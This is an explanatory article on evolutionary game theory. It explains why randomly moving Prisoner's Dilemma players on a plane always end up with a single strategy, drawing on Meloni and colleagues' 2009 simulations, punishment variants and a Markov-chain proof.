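# Why mobility can leave a population with a single strategy in evolutionary games

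## The games, the copying rule and the moving players

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members repeatedly play a simple game with one another, and in which strategies that score higher become more common as the rest decline. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 to explain conflicts between animals, and economists, sociologists and statistical physicists have since adopted it. Many researchers in the field study when individuals who give something up to help others can survive among those who take the help and give none. The answer depends heavily on who meets whom. Players who stay in one place can remain divided between the two types indefinitely, but movement can end that division. In *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players*, Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues (2009) simulated players who move around a plane, and these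 populations always ended up with a single strategy.

Each player in these models is either a cooperator (C), which always helps its partners at a loss to itself, or a defector (D), which accepts help but gives none. Neither type remembers earlier rounds or plans ahead, and a player changes strategy only by copying another player.

### Payoffs

Four numbers define a two-player game of this kind. Two cooperators who meet earn R each (the "reward"), and two defectors earn P each (the "punishment"). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (the "temptation") and the cooperator earns S (the "sucker's payoff"). The order of the four numbers determines the game. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, give the three orderings that researchers study most:

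| Game | Ordering | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | defect | defect |
| Snowdrift game | T > R > S > P | defect | cooperate |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | cooperate | defect |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for example, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors earn 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. The snowdrift game is named after two people stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift that blocks a road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so a player does best by doing the opposite of what the partner does. In the stag hunt, a player does best by matching the partner's choice.

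Many simulations, including the 2009 one, use a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, where the temptation b is greater than 1 and is the only payoff that varies. This is called the "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma because P equals S instead of exceeding it, so a player who faces a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect. The game lies on the border with the snowdrift game. The simplification seems harmless, at least on a lattice, where Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a slightly negative S gives the same qualitative behaviour.

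### Copying

In biology a payoff stands for offspring. Imitation is a convenient substitute, because it lets the more successful strategy gain players while the population keeps a constant size, as Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, explain. The imitation rule that Meloni and colleagues used goes as follows. Every player plays once with each of its neighbours and adds up what it earned. Then each player i picks one neighbour j at random and compares totals. If j earned no more than i, nothing happens. If j earned more, i copies j's strategy with probability

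$$\frac{W_j - W_i}{b\,\max(k_i, k_j)}$$

where W is a player's total for the round and k its number of neighbours. The denominator is the most that either player could possibly have earned, which keeps the result at or below 1. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, call this proportional imitation.

Take a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, and let b = 1.2. The cooperator earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Suppose the defector has four neighbours, three of them cooperators; it earns 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. The cooperator picks the defector one time in three, and then copies it with probability (3.6 − 2)/(1.2 × 4) = 1/3. So its chance of becoming a defector this round is 1/9. (If it picks a cooperating neighbour it may copy that neighbour, but nothing changes.)

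If the same defector's other three neighbours also defect, its whole payoff comes from the cooperator. It earns 1.2, less than the cooperator's 2, so the cooperator will not copy it. The defector may copy the cooperator, since it picks that neighbour one time in four and then switches with probability (2 − 1.2)/4.8 = 1/6. Which of two linked players can copy the other therefore depends on the strategies of their other neighbours.

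Two other rules are common. Under copy-the-best (also called unconditional imitation), each player compares its own total with those of all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of whoever earned most, so chance plays no part. The cooperator in the first example would become a defector if the defector's 3.6 were the highest total, but would stay a cooperator if one of its cooperating neighbours had earned 4. The Fermi rule adds noise, so a player sometimes copies a neighbour who earned less.

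### Who plays with whom

The contact network shows who plays with whom at a given moment. Each player is a dot, and a line joins every two who play each other. If players stay in place on a chessboard and each plays with the eight around it, the lines never change. A player that moves may lose some lines and gain others, so movement can change the network.

A well-mixed population is the opposite extreme from a fixed network: every pair of players is equally likely to meet, whatever their positions. If 100 players, 60 of them cooperators, all play the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with one another, each cooperator earns 59 and each defector earns 60b. Defectors earn more at any mixture, so copying gradually removes the cooperators. The replicator equation describes the same decline for an infinite population.

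A cluster is a connected group of players who use the same strategy. Four cooperators in a row, surrounded by defectors, form one cluster. If the second cooperator switches to defection, the remaining cooperators form two clusters, one of a single player and one of two. Copying a neighbour who uses the same strategy has no effect, so strategies change only along the edges of clusters. Hauert and Szabó (2005) make this point in *Game theory and physics* when they compare these games with models of magnets.

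Percolation is the appearance of a connected group that spans the whole system. On a very large square lattice whose squares are filled at random, a group of occupied squares connected by shared sides reaches from edge to edge once about 59 per cent of the squares are full, according to *Risk and interaction aversion* (2017). On a plane where players interact within distance 1, Meloni and colleagues put the threshold at about 1.43 players per unit of area, or roughly 4.5 neighbours each. Below the threshold, a strategy cannot spread across a population of motionless players, because no chain of neighbours leads from one side to the other.

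An absorbing state is one that the process cannot leave. If everyone cooperates, there is no defector to copy, so everyone goes on cooperating, and the same is true of a population of defectors. Random mutation would let the population leave these states, but the models here mostly omit it. A strategy reaches fixation when it takes over the whole population, and payoffs affect how likely this is. If payoffs had no influence, a lone defector among nine cooperators in a well-mixed population would take over in one run out of ten on average, because each of the ten players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody ends up with.

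### Two ways of staying divided

Work on spatial games began in earnest in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a square lattice. Each player played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours (and in some versions with itself), then all players applied copy-the-best simultaneously. Cooperators would have died out in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice they survived in clusters alongside defectors over a wide range of b. Cooperators inside a cluster earn payoffs from one another, which can outweigh what those at the edge lose to defectors.

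The smallest robust cluster is a 3×3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, with eight neighbours per player. The middle cooperator earns 8, those on the sides earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defectors touch three cooperators and earn 3b, which is between 5 and 8 if b is between 5/3 and 8/3. Every cooperator at the edge stays a cooperator because it can see the middle one, who out-earns all defectors. Every defector bordering the block either out-earns all the cooperators it touches or has a defecting neighbour who does, so no defector converts. This is frozen coexistence, in which both strategies persist because no player has a neighbour from whom it would copy a different strategy. As long as the contact network stays fixed, such a pattern is an absorbing state, as all-C and all-D are.

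Frozen blocks are rare when the starting arrangement is random. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, reran the model on a 100×100 lattice, a thousand times for each value of b. The average share of cooperators fell from 0.43 at b = 1.60 to about 0.0002 just above 5/3. Above that threshold, the only stable clusters were full rectangles at least three players wide. The remaining share is an average of two cooperators per run, or roughly one nine-player block in every four or five runs.

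In active coexistence both strategies also persist, but individual players keep switching. For b between 8/5 and 5/3 (without self-play), Szabó and Fáth describe a lattice on which cooperators and defectors constantly invade each other's territory, with the two kinds of invasion in balance. Some cases are borderline. At b = 1.1 a lone defector among cooperators earns 8.8, so all eight neighbours copy it; the new defectors then lower one another's earnings and turn back into cooperators, and the cycle starts again. This is literally active, since players keep switching, but the pattern only repeats, and Szabó and Fáth group it with the frozen ones. A practical way to tell the cases apart is to count "active sites", the players who have changed strategy since the previous step.

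Much of this depends on copy-the-best. Roca and colleagues compared the rules on the same eight-neighbour lattice and found that the lattice stops favouring cooperation at b of about 1.7 under copy-the-best, but at about 1.15 under proportional imitation. The 3×3 block is also not frozen under proportional imitation. At b = 2, a corner cooperator earns 3. If it happens to pick a defector who earned 6, it defects with probability 3/16, however well the cooperator in the middle is doing.

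A more general reason why proportional imitation rarely freezes a mixed population is that a cooperator and a neighbouring defector usually earn different totals. A cooperator's total is a whole number and a defector's is a whole number times b, so for a generic b the two are never equal, and whichever player earns less will sooner or later copy the other. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues point out in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* that in that case a permanent cooperator never has a permanent defector as a neighbour. A tie is possible for special values of b, but at b = 1.1 it requires a cooperator who earned 11 next to a defector with ten cooperating neighbours. Apart from ties, a mixed population can freeze under this rule only if the two strategies have no contact, for example because one isolated group of players is all cooperators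 and another all defectors.

On a connected network, then, cooperation and defection can coexist indefinitely only if some players keep switching between them. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues observed this in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, using fixed networks of 4,000 players with four neighbours on average. After at least 5,000 rounds of settling in, they followed every player for another 10,000. Some players always cooperated and some always defected, but over a wide range of b the largest group kept switching, even though the overall share of cooperators held steady.

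Chance alone will eventually carry any finite population with active coexistence into an absorbing state, if it can reach one. Szabó and Fáth cite a result that, in a well-mixed population where two strategies coexist, the average time to fixation grows roughly exponentially with the number of players, so coexistence in a large population of this kind is effectively permanent.

### Moving players

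Modellers usually make players move in one of two ways. The older way is to keep the lattice but leave some sites empty. In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, by Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, players occupy a fraction of the sites on a 100×100 lattice and play with up to four neighbours. To move, each player chooses one of the four adjacent sites at random and, if that site is empty, hops there with probability m. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) applies random hopping to the snowdrift game as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses a lattice with empty sites, but its moving players learn by trial and error instead of following a fixed copying rule.

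The other scheme has no lattice. Meloni and colleagues scattered 1,000 players over a square whose opposite edges join up, so a player who walks off one side reappears on the other. Each round, every player takes a step of length v in a new random direction, and its neighbours are then all the players within distance 1. Players don't block each other's movement, and a player can have any number of neighbours, including none. At a very low speed such as v = 0.01, a player needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to drift a distance of 1, because steps in random directions mostly cancel.

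Density is defined differently in the two schemes. On the lattice it is the fraction of sites that are occupied, so it cannot exceed 1. On the plane it is the number of players per unit area, which has no upper limit.

The order of events within a round also matters. On the plane, players move, then play, then copy, so each compares its total with that of someone it has just played. Vainstein and colleagues tried two orders on the lattice. The first, play, copy, move, is the same cycle with a different starting point. In the second, play, move, copy, a player moves before comparing its payoff, so it may compare itself with a new neighbour whose total came from games elsewhere. The two orders produced qualitatively different populations.

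## The 2009 model in which every run ended with one strategy

Earlier models of random movement kept players on the sites of a lattice. Meloni and colleagues asked whether cooperation could survive if players moved freely on a plane, partly because the answer might help engineers design communication between mobile wireless devices such as robots.

### A single run

A run starts with 1,000 players at random positions on the square. Each has an even chance of being a cooperator or a defector, so the initial number of cooperators is usually within about 30 of 500. Most of the published results use a density of 1.30 players per unit of area, which makes the square about 27.7 units wide and gives each player about 4.1 neighbours on average (the density times π, the area of a circle of radius 1). In each round the players move, play and then all copy simultaneously by proportional imitation, after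 which their payoff totals return to zero. They all move at the same speed, and a player's direction does not depend on its strategy, payoff, neighbours or previous direction.

The density of 1.30 is a little below the percolation threshold of about 1.43, so at any moment the contact network usually consists of many separate pieces. About 17 of the 1,000 players have nobody within range. These gaps would be permanent if the players stood still, but with movement, two players who are out of range in one round may be neighbours a few hundred rounds later.

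A run continues until no further change of strategy is possible. As long as a moving population contains both strategies, a cooperator and a defector can still meet and one can copy the other, so a run can stop only when a single strategy is left. The stopping rule therefore partly determines what the simulation can find. The simulation's contribution was to show that the runs do stop. Individuals might have kept switching strategies indefinitely, as they do in many motionless populations.

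### Two endings

At every non-zero speed, the populations ended as either all cooperators or all defectors. Simulations cannot prove that a mixed population would never last, but the next section explains how a proof follows from the model's rules.

The result depends on players continually meeting new partners. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of Cooperation among Mobile Agents*, let players on a plane without edges align their direction with their neighbours'. The players separated into groups that travelled together, the contact network stopped changing, and cooperators and defectors could coexist even though everyone was still moving.

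Meloni and colleagues plotted the share of cooperators over as many as 100,000 rounds for two values of the temptation b, both at speed v = 0.01. The population became all cooperators with b = 1.1 and all defectors with b = 1.3. In both cases, the share of cooperators stayed almost level for long periods and then suddenly rose or fell. Moving populations took longer to settle than motionless ones.

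A researcher who stopped a run during one of these plateaus could easily conclude that the two strategies coexist. Both would be holding steady, and nothing in the curve up to that point would show that one was going to disappear.

Vainstein, Brito and Arenzon (2014), in *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents*, describe the early rounds in more detail. Their model includes the 2009 one as a special case, and they mostly used 1,024 players with b = 1.1 and steps of one hundredth of the interaction distance. The share of cooperators first falls from one half, because defectors easily exploit the small groups that a random start produces. It reaches a minimum after about 100 rounds, and then the surviving clusters of cooperators begin to grow. In a small population, if the last few clusters happen to die out around this minimum, the population ends all-D, even under conditions in which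 those clusters would otherwise have taken over.

### What the fraction of all-C runs measures

Meloni and colleagues ran the model 100 times for each combination of settings and reported F_c, the fraction of runs that ended all-C. If 60 runs end all-C and 40 end all-D, F_c is 0.6.

The average share of cooperators across those 100 final populations is also 0.6. This average is easy to misread, because no run ended with 60 per cent of players cooperating. If every population had settled at 60 per cent cooperators, the average would be the same, but F_c would be zero.

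Vainstein and colleagues therefore subtract F_c from the average share of cooperators to measure coexistence. The difference is 0 in the first example and 0.6 in the second. They report no coexistence in the 2009 model, where players are points without size, but both strategies can persist when players have solid bodies that block one another.

F_c can also mislead on its own. A value of zero could mean that all 100 runs ended all-D or that all 100 stayed mixed. Readers can treat the runs it leaves out as all-D only because of the separate finding that moving populations never stayed mixed. The same caution applies to papers that give only averages, such as *Velocity-enhanced Cooperation of Moving Agents playing Public Goods Games* (Cardillo, Meloni and colleagues, 2012), which plots the average level of cooperation for a group version of the game.

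F_c is best understood as an estimate of the chance that a random half-and-half start leads to all-C. With 100 runs, the standard error can be as large as 5 percentage points, and a result of zero is compatible with a true chance of up to about 3 per cent. The limits in the next few paragraphs are therefore approximate.

At the lowest speeds with b = 1.1, every run ended all-C. At speeds between these and the ones at which cooperators always lose, identical settings sometimes produce all-C and sometimes all-D. The abstract of the 2009 paper describes all-C as the only end state when temptation and speed are "not too high", which is true of the lowest speeds but can also mislead readers about the intermediate ones.

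### When cooperators win

At a temptation of b = 1.1 and a density of 1.30, F_c is 1 for slow players. It falls as speed increases and reaches zero at about v = 0.05. Slow players can sustain cooperation up to about b = 1.3, and this limit falls as speed rises. Above about v = 0.1, no run ended with only cooperators at any temptation Meloni and colleagues tried.

According to the 2009 paper, cooperation fails above a certain speed because fast players meet a completely different set of partners each round, as in a well-mixed population, where defectors win. This is surely right for very high speeds, but cooperation fails long before partners change that quickly. At v = 0.05, a player loses only about 4 per cent of its neighbours from one round to the next. However, it drifts a distance of 1 in only about 400 rounds, compared with about 10,000 at v = 0.01. Clusters of cooperators need hundreds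 or thousands of rounds to recover from their early losses, so a plausible explanation is that at v = 0.05 they disperse before they have had time to grow.

*Evolution of Cooperation in Packet Forwarding with the Random Waypoint Model*, by Hudack, Gemelli and Oh, gives some support to this. They kept the 2009 density, population size and copying rule, but each player walked in a straight line to a random destination and then chose another. Cooperation now required a much lower speed. At a given speed, players gained and lost contacts almost as often per round as they did with random headings, but at low speeds two neighbours stayed together far longer when both kept changing direction. A player who walks straight at v = 0.01 has left its old neighbourhood after about 100 rounds, whereas one who keeps turning may still be nearby after several thousand. Losing one another permanently seems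 to hurt cooperators more than the number of contacts that change in a single round.

At b = 1.1 and v = 0.01, cooperators did best at densities between about 0.9 and 3, or roughly three to nine neighbours on average. In sparser populations, cooperators rarely meet enough others to form clusters. Above a density of 3, F_c decays exponentially and reaches zero at about 7, where a player has 22 neighbours on average. Meloni and colleagues also attribute this decline to mixing, because in a dense population almost all nearby players play with one another.

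But part of the decline at high density is due to the small population. Vainstein and colleagues repeated their simulations with up to 16,384 players, and all-C won over a wider range in the larger populations. Some of the earlier all-D results at high density had occurred only because cooperators died out by chance during the early minimum. (These simulations varied the interaction distance instead of the density, and the extinctions appear from the equivalent of a density of about 4 in the 2009 model.) The all-C range still stopped widening as the population grew, so cooperators do lose when the density is high enough. But the upper figure of 3 applies to populations of about 1,000 and would probably be higher in larger ones.

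### Standing still, moving slowly and moving fast

Amor and Fort (2011), in *Effects of punishment in a mobile population playing the prisoner’s dilemma game*, reran the model with the same population size, density and copying rule. They were mainly interested in punishment, but they also ran it without any. At b = 1.1, more than 20 per cent of a motionless population were still cooperators at the end, alongside a majority of defectors. At v = 0.2 everyone became a defector. Together with the 2009 result for v = 0.01, this gives three different outcomes for the same game and the same copying rule:

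| Speed at b = 1.1 | Final population |
|---|---|
| 0 | mixed, with over 20 per cent cooperators on average |
| 0.01 | all cooperators |
| 0.2 | all defectors |

The figure for v = 0 is also an average over 100 runs, but a split between all-C and all-D runs is practically impossible in this case. Amor and Fort point out that some players start with no neighbours and, if nobody moves, never play or copy anyone, so they keep their initial strategy. Each run has about 17 such players, each equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector, so the chance that all 17 start with the same strategy is about 1 in 65,000.

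Isolated players are enough to prevent a uniform ending, but they account for very little of the 20 per cent. On average only eight or nine of them are cooperators, less than 1 per cent of the population, so most of the surviving cooperators must have neighbours. Some probably belong to small detached groups that became all-C on their own, and others to clusters that survive next to defectors. Amor and Fort attribute the cooperators' survival to clusters, and they note that only a few isolated cooperators remain when temptation is high.

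Meloni and colleagues conclude that mobility has a positive effect, and the rise from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent looks like strong evidence that slow movement helps cooperators. But *Random Diffusion and Cooperation in Continuous Two-Dimensional Space* (2014), a systematic study of several games on a plane, found no more cooperation than in the motionless case when all players moved at the same constant speed and copied in proportion to the difference in payoffs.

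The two findings may be compatible if the benefit occurs only in a small range of settings. In the 2014 simulations by Vainstein and colleagues, which used players with solid bodies for this comparison, slow movement raised cooperation only when the interaction distance was short relative to the typical spacing between players. At longer interaction distances, moving slowly and standing still gave almost the same result. The 2009 model's density of 1.30 corresponds to a short interaction distance, at which players depend on movement to meet anyone outside their own small group. The 2009 setting is therefore unusually favourable for showing that movement helps cooperators. This matters less for the finding that only one strategy survives, which held at every speed, whichever strategy won.

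In both the 2009 model and Amor and Fort's model without punishment, cooperators win when speed and temptation are both low, and the temptation they can withstand falls at higher speeds. Amor and Fort write that their limits for cooperation agree well with the 2009 ones, but the numbers differ more than that suggests.

| Limit for cooperation, density 1.30 | Meloni and colleagues | Amor and Fort |
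|---|---|---|
| Highest temptation, slow players | about 1.3 | just under 1.2 |
| Highest speed, at any temptation | about 0.1 | about 0.2 |
| Outcome at b = 1.1, v = 0.1 | all-D | all-C still possible |

The two papers may give different temptation limits because they define the limit differently. In the 2009 paper, it is the point at which none of 100 runs ends all-C, while Amor and Fort mark the boundary between a region of all-C and a region of all-D. That boundary should fall below the point at which no run ends all-C, and Amor and Fort's 1.2 is below the 2009 paper's 1.3. By the same reasoning, their speed limit should also be below the 2009 figure, but it is twice as high, and neither paper explains why. The speed limit is therefore known only to within a factor of about two, even for a model whose rules are fully specified.

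### Punishment changes the winner

In the version with punishment, a cooperator who has just played a defector punishes it with some probability. The punisher loses 1 unit of payoff and the defector loses 3. At b = 1.1 and v = 0.2, the population became all-D without punishment, but all-C when cooperators punished after 10 per cent of such encounters. Amor and Fort again found only these two end states, so punishment changed which strategy won but did not let both survive.

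Even a rate of 10 per cent is enough to change the game. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.1 but loses 3 units one time in ten, so it averages 0.8. A cooperator who meets another cooperator earns 1. Defecting against a cooperator now pays less than cooperating with it, and the average payoffs are those of a stag hunt, in which a player does best by matching its partner.

Amor and Fort also allowed what they call nonsocial punishment, in which defectors punish anyone and cooperators punish other cooperators. The average payoffs for b = 1.1 follow from the same arithmetic, and they match the outcomes at v = 0.2 in all four cases:

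| Punishment | C meets C | D meets C | C meets D | D meets D | Game on average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | weak Prisoner's Dilemma | all-D |
| C punishes D, 10% | 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | stag hunt | all-C |
| The same, plus 5% nonsocial | 0.8 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.2 | stag hunt | all-C |
| The same, plus 10% nonsocial | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | weak Prisoner's Dilemma | all-D |

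With 5 per cent nonsocial punishment, cooperators in a well-mixed population would do better than defectors only if they made up more than half of it. Amor and Fort followed one run with these payoffs on the plane at v = 0.1. The share of cooperators fell from one half to about 0.35 after 100 rounds, low enough for them to lose in a well-mixed population. It then recovered to about 0.7 by round 1,000, and the population became all-C in round 5,693. Cooperators recovered because they formed clusters, where they met one another more often than their overall share would suggest. They went on punishing each other, however, so each earned about 3.3 per round instead of the 4.1 they would have earned without nonsocial punishment.

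The averages also help explain how far punishment extends the range of cooperation. When cooperators punish 10 per cent of the time and nobody else punishes, slow players sustain cooperation up to b = 1.45 instead of just under 1.2. A defector facing a cooperator then earns 1.45 − 0.3 = 1.15 on average, which is close to the limit without punishment. The highest speed at which cooperation survives rises from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When cooperators punish 30 per cent of the time, they win at every speed up to 1 as long as b is below 1.45. The game is then a stag hunt that cooperators can win from an even start in a well-mixed population, so they no longer depend on staying close together.

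Amor and Fort repeated all four cases with motionless players. Cooperators who punished 10 per cent of the time reached only about 90 per cent of the population. Under the heaviest nonsocial punishment, defectors nearly took over, but slightly more than 3 per cent of players were still cooperators at the end. When players moved at v = 0.2 with the same payoffs, no defectors remained in the first case and no cooperators in the second.

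## Why a moving population does not stay divided

The rules of the 2009 model imply that the two endings Meloni and colleagues found by simulation are the only ones. The derivation below is not part of their paper. It needs four premises:

1. The population is finite.
2. Players copy strategies and never invent them.
3. Movement can bring any players together, wherever they are now.
4. From every mixed population, some sequence of meetings leads to a uniform one, and each step in the sequence has a probability above zero.

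If all four hold, the population becomes all-C or all-D with probability one.

### From a possible ending to a certain one

The 2009 model is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next round depend only on the present state. The state consists of every player's position and strategy. It doesn't need to include payoffs or headings, because payoffs reset to zero after each round and each player's new heading is independent of its old one.

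LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the idea with a drunk man on a street that has his home at corner 0 and a bar at corner 4. At corners 1, 2 and 3 he walks left or right with equal probability, and he stays at home or the bar once he gets there. Although he could walk between the middle corners forever, the chance that he is still walking halves every two steps, whichever of them he starts from, and is 1 in 1,024 after 20 steps.

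The general proof works the same way. Suppose that, from any state, the chance that the process is still going after m steps is at most p, where p is some fixed number below 1. Then the chance that it is still going is at most p² after 2m steps and p³ after 3m steps. These powers shrink towards zero even if p is 0.999999.

The textbook theorem covers chains with finitely many states, whereas positions on a plane vary continuously. The proof still applies because it uses only m and p, but the same m and p must work for every state. This condition depends on the population being finite and the square being bounded. With infinitely many players, or players who could be any distance apart, no fixed number of rounds would be enough.

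When players can only copy one another, a uniform population stays uniform. Many models deliberately drop this restriction. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), for example, adds mutation, a small chance that a player adopts a random strategy, because evolution would otherwise stop at the first uniform state. But rare mutation doesn't bring back a lasting mixture. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) proves, for a broad class of models, that the share of time a population spends mixed goes to zero as the mutation rate does.

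### A route to all-D

The remaining work is to find a sequence of meetings that ends in a uniform population. Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with nobody else in range. The cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns b. Each has one neighbour, so under the 2009 rule the cooperator copies the defector with probability

$$\frac{b - 0}{b \times 1} = 1$$

The defector never copies the cooperator, who earned less. One defector could therefore convert an entire population by meeting the cooperators one at a time.

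This argument has a gap, because it works only if the other players leave each pair alone and keep their own strategies in the meantime. They can't do this just by spreading out until all players are more than distance 1 apart, because that is possible only up to a density of about 1.15 players per unit of area (the limit for packing equal discs), and the 2009 density was 1.30.

A less natural case fills the gap in the argument. Suppose all 1,000 players wander into the same patch, less than 1 across, which is possible because they are points without size. All of them are then neighbours, so every defector earns more than every cooperator, as in a well-mixed population. No defector can copy a cooperator, but every cooperator has some chance of copying a defector, so there is some chance that all the cooperators switch in the same round.

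With ten players, six of them cooperators, and b = 1.1, each cooperator earns 5 and each defector earns 6.6. A cooperator picks a defector with probability 4/9 and then copies it with probability 1.6/(1.1 × 9) ≈ 0.16, so it switches with probability about 0.07. The probability that all six switch at once is about one in seven million.

Copying on the way to the patch doesn't affect whether the players get there, since their headings don't depend on their strategies. If they arrive with a single strategy, the run is already over. If they arrive mixed, all-D is possible in that same round. No two points on the 2009 square are more than about 19.6 apart, so at v = 0.01 everyone can reach the patch within 2,000 rounds. All-D is therefore reachable from every mixed state, which completes the proof.

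In the class of models that *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* covers, every mixed state is temporary when there is no mutation. These models satisfy a "Fixation Axiom", which requires that at least one position be able to spread its contents to all the others through events that are possible in every state. The axiom is meant to exclude populations made up of isolated parts, but it also excludes the 2009 copying rule, so the general result does not cover that rule. Any player might be the only cooperator left, and under the 2009 rule nobody copies a lone cooperator. The Fermi rule avoids this problem because its noise lets players copy even a lone cooperator.

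### All-C needs at least three cooperators

A defector becomes a cooperator only by copying a cooperating neighbour who earned more than it did. The defector earned at least b from that neighbour alone. Since b is between 1 and 2, the cooperator must have earned at least 2, which requires at least two cooperating neighbours, making at least three cooperators in total.

Three can be enough. Let b = 1.1, and suppose a cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, who has no other contacts. The cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 1.1. The defector switches with probability

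$$\frac{2 - 1.1}{3 \times 1.1} \approx 0.27$$

and none of the cooperators can switch in that round. If the central cooperator had ten cooperating neighbours instead of two, the probability would be about 0.74. Cooperators who gather in one place could convert isolated defectors one after another in this way until none remained.

Once only one or two cooperators are left, no defector can switch, and the population is bound to end all-D. With three, a defector may be able to switch, but cooperation can still die out. If each of the three is alone with a defector when the players receive their payoffs, all three defect in the next round.

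None of this weakens the proof, which requires only one reachable ending from each mixed state. But the proof reveals little about which strategy usually wins, because a reachable ending can be too unlikely to occur in any run. All-D is reachable from every mixed state, yet at b = 1.1 the slowest populations in the 2009 simulations ended all-C every time.

The asymmetry would matter more if mutation were possible. A single defector that arose in an all-C population could take over, but as long as b is below 2, a single cooperator in an all-D population would need two more to arise before it disappeared. If mutations were rare enough, the population would therefore spend nearly all its time all-D, even at settings where a half-and-half start almost always leads to all-C.

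### What standing still changes

When players stand still, the premise that they are brought together fails. *Fixation location in structured populations* (2026) includes a formal version of this for fixed networks: a new type cannot take over if there is any position it cannot reach from where it started.

The motionless version of the 2009 model usually contains some players that no one else can reach. Dall and Christensen, in *Random Geometric Graphs*, describe networks of this kind, in which points at random positions connect if they are close enough. The number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of players with none is $e^{-\pi\rho}$, where ρ is the density. At a density of 1.30 this share is 1.7 per cent, which accounts for the 17 isolated players in 1,000.

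Small detached groups have the same effect. A similar calculation gives about eight detached pairs per 1,000 players. If one member of a pair cooperates and the other defects, both are defectors after the first round, by the same arithmetic as before. But on average two of the eight pairs start with two cooperators, who never have a defector to copy. Strategies in larger detached groups also evolve without outside influence.

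These problems continue past the percolation threshold, which Mertens and Moore (2012), in *Continuum Percolation Thresholds in Two Dimensions*, put more precisely at the equivalent of 1.436 players per unit of area. Percolation guarantees only that one connected group spans the square, so some players may still be outside it. In large networks of this type, the chance that everyone is connected approaches the chance that nobody is isolated, a result that *Isolation and connectivity in random geometric graphs with self-similar intensity measures* (2017) takes from earlier work. With 1,000 players, about 11 are still isolated at the threshold, and the expected number does not fall to one until the density reaches about 2.2. Between 1.44 and 2.2, therefore, a motionless population percolates but usually still can't become uniform.

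A population can stay divided even when its network connects every player, directly or through others, if that network never changes. In one example, b = 1.1 and five players never move. Players 1, 2 and 3 are cooperators and all neighbour one another. Player 4's only neighbours are players 3 and 5. Player 5 is a defector whose only neighbour is player 4.

- While player 4 defects, it earns 1.1 and player 3 earns 2. Player 4 may copy player 3, but player 3 never copies player 4.
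- While player 4 cooperates, it earns 1 and player 5 earns 1.1. Player 4 may copy player 5, but player 5 never copies player 4.

So player 4 switches back and forth forever, cooperating in six rounds out of seven on average, and the other four never change. The population is finite and connected, and everyone follows the 2009 copying rule, but no sequence of events leads to all five players using the same strategy. Larger fixed networks contain the same arrangement, and Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that the permanent cooperators could form several separate clusters on networks with randomly placed links.

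Movement breaks up the five-player arrangement. Player 5 can walk over to player 1 after the others have left, and then player 1 defects with certainty. The proof requires players to meet in new combinations, and connecting them through a chain of intermediaries is not enough.

Movement also overcomes the gaps in a sparse population. In *Tight Bounds on Information Dissemination in Sparse Mobile Networks*, Pettarin, Pietracaprina and colleagues (2011) studied k agents walking at random on a grid of n points. A rumour starts with one agent and, in every step, passes to everyone in the same connected group. Below the percolation threshold these groups are tiny, but the rumour still reaches all the agents in about $n/\sqrt{k}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. A longer transmission range hardly helps below the threshold, because most of the time is spent waiting for agents in separate groups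 to meet.

A strategy is harder to spread than a rumour because a player may decline to copy it or may drop it later, whereas agents in this model always accept the rumour and never forget it. The result therefore supports the premise that everyone can be reached, but it does not show which strategy, if any, will spread.

### Moving without changing partners

In the 2009 model, raising v above zero makes players both move and change partners. The flocking model of Chen and colleagues separates these two effects.

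The simulations started with 1,000 players placed at random in a 10 × 10 square on an unbounded plane. All players travelled at the same speed, and in each round every player adopted the average heading of itself and its neighbours. In a Prisoner's Dilemma run with b = 1.25, an interaction distance of 0.5 and v = 0.05, players stopped meeting anyone new after about 500 rounds. By then the population had split into flocks travelling in different directions. Some flocks were all cooperators, some were all defectors and some were mixed. From about round 1,000 the overall share of cooperators fluctuated around a steady level.

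This population stayed mixed even though its players kept moving, so motion by itself does not remove a strategy. The players had stopped changing partners, which left each flock in the same position as a detached group of motionless players. Chen and colleagues explain the contrast with the 2009 model this way. Independent random headings keep partnerships changing, whereas alignment gradually fixes them, and the absence of boundaries keeps them fixed. On a square with joined edges, flocks with different headings would run into each other again.

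The unbounded plane would not have been enough without alignment. Two players who keep choosing independent random headings on an infinite plane come back within range of each other with probability one, because a random walk in two dimensions always returns to the neighbourhood of its starting point. (The average wait is infinite, so this is not much comfort to anyone running a simulation.)

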